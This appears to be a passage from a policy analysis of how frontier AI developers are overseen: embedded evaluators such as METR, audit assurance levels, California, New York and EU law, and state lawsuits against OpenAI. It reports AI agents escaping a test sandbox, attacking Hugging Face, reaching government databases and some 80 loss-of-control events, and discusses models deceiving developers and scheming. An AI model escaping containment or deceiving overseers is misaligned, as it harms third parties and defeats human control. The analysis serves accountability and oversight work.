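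| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions in fixed categories | The assessor, subject to redactions and, for Transluce, a ban on some results | The regulator, which keeps its reports confidential |
| Who can end the arrangement? | Presumably either side | Presumably either side; some engagements have fixed lengths | Not the bank, as long as it remains under that regulator |
| Can a finding stop the activity? | No | No | Yes, if the regulator acts on it |

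Embedded evaluators most resemble bank examiners in their access. Both can notice a problem while it develops and ask a follow-up question the same afternoon. They differ most in authority. An examiner from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, can by law inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The Comptroller can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its executives. In the terms used here, an examination can be the first step of a review, and the bank has an appeal because it can challenge a formal order in court.

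Who pays an evaluator matters less than whether the company being evaluated can replace it or stop cooperating. National banks pay for their own supervision, but they cannot withhold the fee from a strict examiner or hire a more lenient one, though a bank can change its main regulator by exchanging its national charter for a state one. METR, by contrast, refuses even donations from employees of the leading AI developers, but any of those companies could stop cooperating with it. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably survive a dispute with any one of them, though it would have less to study.

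METR has more freedom to publish than bank examiners do. American regulators treat examination reports as confidential, and a bank may not publish its own. Examinations can work without publication because the findings go to an agency that can act on them. METR gives its findings on Anthropic to the company itself, which may disregard them, so most of METR's influence depends on what it can tell everyone else.

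Regulators also don't always use their legal powers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings against it, and the Federal Reserve concluded that its own staff had seen serious weaknesses but had not acted forcefully enough. Examiners who spend years inside a bank may also begin to think like its employees. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a professor, to study how it had failed before the 2008 crisis, and he reported that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks. METR's six employees now share an office with the people whose work they assess, and will have to guard against the same thing.

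### A proposal for auditing

Brundage and colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing* in January 2026, before either company had offered employee-like access. The paper sets out four assurance levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify given how much the auditor sees and how much they have to trust the company.

At the first level, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time, with some non-public information, and take much of what the developer tells them on trust. At the second, they also examine the company's practices and get more internal records, so they can check more of its statements themselves. The proposal treats the second level as a realistic near-term aim for the most advanced developers. The third level would require deeper access and more continuous checking. At the fourth, auditors would verify the company's claims continuously, using methods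 that should work even if the company tried to deceive them.

Transluce's six weeks with selected models and tests seem to fit the first level. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to the second, because its staff can look across the company and check what people tell them against internal records. That position is still far from the fourth level. METR acknowledged in 2025 that its review practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game them. Employee-like access makes deception harder, but Anthropic still runs the systems in which METR looks for evidence.

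To protect auditors' independence, the proposal calls for disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors, standard terms of engagement, and ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. One complaint by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, is that OpenAI could give each assessor very different conditions. Standard terms would address this complaint and also stop a developer from looking for the least demanding evaluator. Neither Anthropic's tiers nor OpenAI's agreements do this, since each company decides which evaluators get which terms.

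### Methods, staff and time

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, calls third-party assessment of AI "relatively nascent" and says outside assessments can complement but not replace a company's own safety work. That view obviously serves developers' interests, but it is hard to dispute that the methods are immature. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, admitted that the investigators lacked good ways to understand what large groups of AI agents were doing or trying to do.

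The developers lack those methods too, so the lack is a better reason to limit what an evaluator claims than to leave the judgment to developers. An evaluator who certified a model as safe would be inventing the standard. Given what is known now, a certificate would be less suitable than METR's published disagreements with Anthropic, in which METR explains where an argument is weak and how unsure it is. Outsiders may also develop some methods faster than developers can. Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs, but argues that detecting scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own goals) requires expertise that product development does not. One evaluator can build up that expertise and use it at several companies, if they give it access.

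The shortage of people is harder to answer. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a leading AI developer. He expects the team to spend most of its time keeping up with the large volume of documents that comes with employee-level access. Six people are already a large commitment for METR, which lists 27 technical staff on its website and also has work to do at OpenAI.

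Evaluators can read more material by using AI, but their analysis becomes less reliable. The Hugging Face investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt said the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. If evaluators use models from the company under investigation, Ghanem and Al-Bander's calculations about shared blind spots also apply.

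Those investigators had six days on site at OpenAI, two at first and the rest after two further invitations, to examine an attack that involved about 700 agents. That may be enough to establish what happened, but it leaves little time to pursue an unexpected lead. Permanent staff have an advantage because they don't have to learn how a company works each time something goes wrong. Evaluators can answer a narrow question quickly. METR published a summary of its own tests of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the day Anthropic released the model, but its broader reviews of Anthropic's reasoning have taken much longer.

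### Whether an evaluator can stop a release

If METR's team concluded that Anthropic's newest model was too dangerous to release, METR could tell the company and later the public, but Anthropic's chief executive and scaling officer could still release it. OpenAI could likewise release a model despite objections from its four assessors. Employee-like access improves these audits but does not make them reviews, because the evaluators cannot block a release.

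An audit can still reach someone inside the company who has the power to say no. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board has used that power. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused delays on many other occasions. He said that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's plans to restructure as an ordinary company, found the delays encouraging but noted that the public knows little about when and why they happened.

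Assessors who reported directly to that committee, rather than through the staff whose work they examine, could give it an independent reason to delay a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could use METR's findings similarly in the few cases that require its approval. Transluce may get closest to the release decision, because its planned second assessment will include information on how test results affect releases. The company would still be reviewing itself, though with better evidence.

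A developer could go further and promise not to release a model until its evaluator had published an opinion on it. Customers, investors and officials would then learn of any disagreement in time to respond. But the developer would still make the final decision, and the evaluator could not enforce the promise if the developer broke it under commercial pressure.

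## Laws and lawsuits that can overrule an AI developer

A state can make a developer keep a promise by turning it into a legal duty, which an evaluator cannot do. The laws in force or enacted by December 2026 do one or more of four things: they require a developer to publish its own verdict on a model, require an outsider to examine that verdict, punish the developer for misstating it or breaking its own rules, or let someone else's decision replace it. American statutes written for AI mostly rely on publication and punishment. The European Commission can go further, as can ordinary courts applying much older law.

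### Publishing the rules and keeping to them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies most strictly to developers with revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they define capability thresholds, what safeguards they apply and how they use outside assessors. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part. A developer that consulted no outsiders can comply by reporting that.

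The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds, and it may change them as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But once a rule is in the framework, breaking it is illegal. If a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a framework published under the Act, the attorney general could ask a court to decide what the wording meant, and the company's own reading would no longer be final. The developer's critics could not bring that case themselves, and a ruling would probably come long after the release.

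SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The experiments on biased judging suggest that a developer's staff may sincerely believe a verdict that an impartial person would find unreasonable. Because the exemption requires both conditions, a court could penalise the developer for stating that verdict without proof that anyone lied.

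Legislators added that exemption late, along with other concessions. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is small compared with the income from a leading model. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Employees with certain safety duties can still report serious concerns to the attorney general, and a developer may not punish them for it or forbid it by contract. These employees partly fill the role of the informed complainant in Shavell's model of appeals, but a contractor who sees the same test results has less protection.

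A gap in the Act's incident-reporting rules became obvious within seven months. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that OpenAI did not have to tell the state about the Hugging Face attack, because the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the Act's text is less clear on that point. One clause does cover a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, even if nobody is hurt. It exempts only tests designed to produce such deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. But the clause applies only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgment first.

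New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 was stronger because it would have banned releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban would have let a court decide whether a developer should have released a model, but the governor and the legislature agreed to drop it.

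California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had already vetoed a bill with a similar ban, SB 1047, in 2024. He argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, then wrote SB 53 and told KQED that he had worked with Newsom on a bill the governor would sign.

### Laws about auditors

Illinois requires more scrutiny than California or New York. Its SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of developers from 2028, so developers will no longer be able to avoid embarrassing findings by not inviting outside auditors. But the developer still decides whether to release a model, and because the audits are yearly, auditors may examine a model months after people began using it.

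California's SB 813, which Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates state-approved auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the framework voluntary in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their expertise and independence from the companies they assess. It must also set up procedures for suspending or dismissing them for reasons that include conflicts of interest and misleading reports.

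Under SB 813, a verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. The auditors in Gujarat would have met that condition on paper, even though the factories could replace them. But the bill also requires the agency to consider whether a verifier is free from the developer's control, so the agency could write stricter rules about who chooses the verifier and how easily a developer can replace it.

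In the 2025 version of another California measure, AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that people have a way to report auditors' misconduct. Such a register can expose a careless auditor, but it gives the state no power over the model the auditor examined.

### The European Commission's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a proper review. Its rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks, have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

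The Commission's AI Office can start by demanding documents. If they don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access to the model, including its source code. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

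The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that refuses one can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the limit would be €1.2 billion. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The people at risk have no equivalent appeal, but the Act gives them a partial substitute. A scientific panel of experts independent of the developers can alert the Commission if it suspects that an AI model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The panel somewhat resembles the public advocate proposed in the model of appeals, although it can only prompt an investigation.

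Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so the Commission would normally act after people had started using it. Withdrawal is a poor remedy if anyone can download the model and keep a copy. The Commission's powers concern models on the European market, but it is less clear how far they apply to a model that a developer uses only in its own laboratory, like the unreleased one that took part in the Hugging Face attack.

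A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Independent experts drafted it after consulting developers and others, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Each signatory still writes its own framework and decides which levels of risk are acceptable, but it must justify them to the AI Office. For a model with systemic risk, it must also appoint qualified independent evaluators in addition to its own testers, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The developer initially judges whether either exception applies, but the AI Office can disagree.

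The table shows who holds the main powers under each arrangement. The last row concerns laws that apply to every business.

| | Who writes the standard? | Who judges compliance? | Can anyone block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer, on subjects the Act lists | A court, if the attorney general sues | The Act gives no agency that power |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer, on subjects the Act lists | A state office; a court, if the attorney general sues | The Act gives no agency that power |
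| Illinois's SB 315 | Legislators require the audit | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | The auditor cannot |
| California's SB 813 | A state agency, for verifiers only | A verifier, if a developer hires one | No |
| EU AI Act | EU legislators, with details in the code and developers' frameworks | The European Commission, subject to the Court of Justice | The Commission can have a model restricted or withdrawn |
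| White House Accord | The companies and the White House | The companies and their auditors | No |
| General law | Legislators and judges, over many cases | A court | A court can order a company to stop |

### An accord without a court

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, use an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord morally binding and said he would name someone to oversee it.

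Nobody can enforce it directly. Congress did not pass it, so breaking it is not an offence. It does not give any agency the power to fine a company or hold back a model, or give injured people the right to sue. Whoever oversees it can complain to a company or criticise the company in public. A president can also put pressure on a company in other ways, such as through government contracts, but that would be a political choice rather than a review with known rules and a right of appeal.

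The accord could still gain some legal force indirectly. If a company told customers that an outside auditor had checked its controls when none had, a state could sue it for deceiving them. The court would be enforcing the law against deception, whatever the accord's terms.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta made a similar argument about OpenAI's own assurances on 16 November 2026, when he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two laws that are not specific to AI.

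The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but failed to follow its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that allowing agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission was itself a violation.

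The second is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, such as blocking a road or fouling a river. A court asks whether the interference is substantial and unreasonable, partly by weighing the harm against the social value of the conduct. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, California argues that the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the value of unsafe testing.

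Hugging Face alone might not count as a community, so the other incidents matter to this claim. The complaint states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and alleges that some of the agents reached foreign government databases with health information. International Business Times UK points out that the figure comes from OpenAI's own reports of lost control and does not mean 80 confirmed attacks.

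The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. For 80 violations, that would be $200,000 per defendant. But when a company has misled the public, courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. A California trial judge did so in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, and in 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 per violation.

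OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta disputes that OpenAI cooperated. His office served a subpoena in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), and the complaint alleges that the company answered with blog posts, other public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

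These are allegations, and coverage up to late November reported no ruling on any of them. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published about a week after the filing, mentions no further step in court.

### How a court can judge safety without an AI licence

A court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably without a licensing law. Judges routinely do this with doctors, builders and drivers, using expert witnesses and documents that the parties must disclose. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would be evidence of what the company thought necessary, but it would not bind the judge, who could find that OpenAI had followed its own rules and still endangered the public.

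California has used nuisance law this way before. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, because they or their predecessors had promoted it for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. They had to pay for inspecting and repairing houses, and eventually settled for $305 million. But other courts have resisted expanding the doctrine. In 2021 Oklahoma's supreme court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, reasoning that nuisance law was not meant to regulate the sale of lawful products. OpenAI's case concerns conduct in its own laboratory rather than a product it sold, so the claim may fit the traditional doctrine more easily.

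If the state wins, the judge could forbid certain tests until OpenAI had secured the environment where it runs them. OpenAI would have to obey unless a higher court intervened, even if it considered the environment safe. None of the evaluators that developers have let in has that power. But a court acts only when someone sues, usually after some harm has occurred, and a final judgment can take years. The state could get an injunction earlier if it showed that waiting would be too dangerous.

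Lawsuits may also discourage candour. Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks to argue that the attack was foreseeable, and OpenAI's own count of loss-of-control incidents to argue that the danger continues. A company's lawyers may conclude that it should write fewer warnings and count less carefully. Laws that require disclosure reduce this problem, because staying silent then carries a legal risk too.

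Florida made similar claims when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's effects on its users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes the suit's ten counts, which include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. In August, the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack. An attorney general can subpoena records before deciding whether to sue, so a developer may have to answer questions that it could decline if an evaluator asked them.

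In November, four advocacy groups prepared a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their systems, and that they "must be stopped". It quotes their chief executives' estimates of the danger. Since 2004, California has allowed private parties, unlike Bonta, to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. This is an obstacle because most people at risk from a future model have not yet lost either.

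### Licensed independent verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, propose that governments license independent verifiers. They want outside judgment to come earlier and from people with more technical knowledge than a court or legislature has. Hadfield had developed a similar idea, called regulatory markets, with Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic.

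A government would first decide what outcomes it wanted, such as a limit on the risk that a model helps someone make a weapon. Private organisations would then propose ways of testing for those outcomes and apply for a licence. Developers would choose among the licensed verifiers and pay them. The government would check whether the verifiers' methods worked and could revoke a licence. Elected officials would decide how much risk is acceptable, and specialists could improve the tests as the technology changed. This division addresses Dean Ball's worry that a law could lock in bad tests.

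SB 813 began as a version of this plan. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the first draft, which would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. Immunity would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also have made them readier to take risks, because they would have borne less of the harm. A lenient verifier could have approved a bad model and thereby prevented its victims from suing.

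According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a later draft would have created a state commission to publish standards for auditors, including advanced standards that went beyond legal requirements. The enacted law has neither the immunity nor the commission. A court may consider an audit under the new standards as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case. Courts can therefore still disagree with the audit, but developers have much less reason to hire a verifier. They might still hire one to reassure customers or insurers, or to have evidence to show a judge.

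### Objections to outside control

The most common objection is that governments know too little. California sends reports of critical AI incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, which mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. In the economic model, a reviewer who made too many mistakes did more harm than good. The objection is a serious argument against giving a weak agency a veto over every release, but it is less persuasive against the European arrangement, where the Commission can concentrate on models that its experts or other evidence give it reason to suspect, and can bring in outside specialists to examine them.

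Licensed verifiers would bring in more expertise, but they may come to serve the developers they are supposed to check. If developers choose among competing verifiers, the most lenient may get the most business. The government is supposed to prevent this by revoking licences, but it would need to recognise a bad test, which takes some of the expertise it hoped to get from the verifiers. SB 813 also requires the working groups that help the state with its standards to include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the subject best but have an obvious interest in the result. The state could reduce the danger of favouritism by assigning verifiers to developers at random and having a second verifier repeat some of the tests, as the reformers did in Gujarat.

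Outside approval would also take time. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026, while Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 seven weeks apart. Anthropic could not have kept to that schedule if each model had to wait for an eleven-week examination that started after training. Some people would welcome the delay, but it would hurt defenders who needed a model to find flaws in their software. A reviewer who followed the model during training could finish sooner, as a regulator does by examining an aircraft while the manufacturer is still designing it.

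Finally, developers complain about having to satisfy many governments at once. California allows 15 days to report most critical incidents, and New York allows 72 hours. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of the computing power that California uses to define a frontier model. These differences cost money, but a developer can usually comply with every rule by following the strictest one. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on catastrophic risk. Courts could create a harder conflict if two judges ordered incompatible changes to the same testing system. A federal law could prevent that by letting one body decide, but if that body were weak or captured, no state could correct it.
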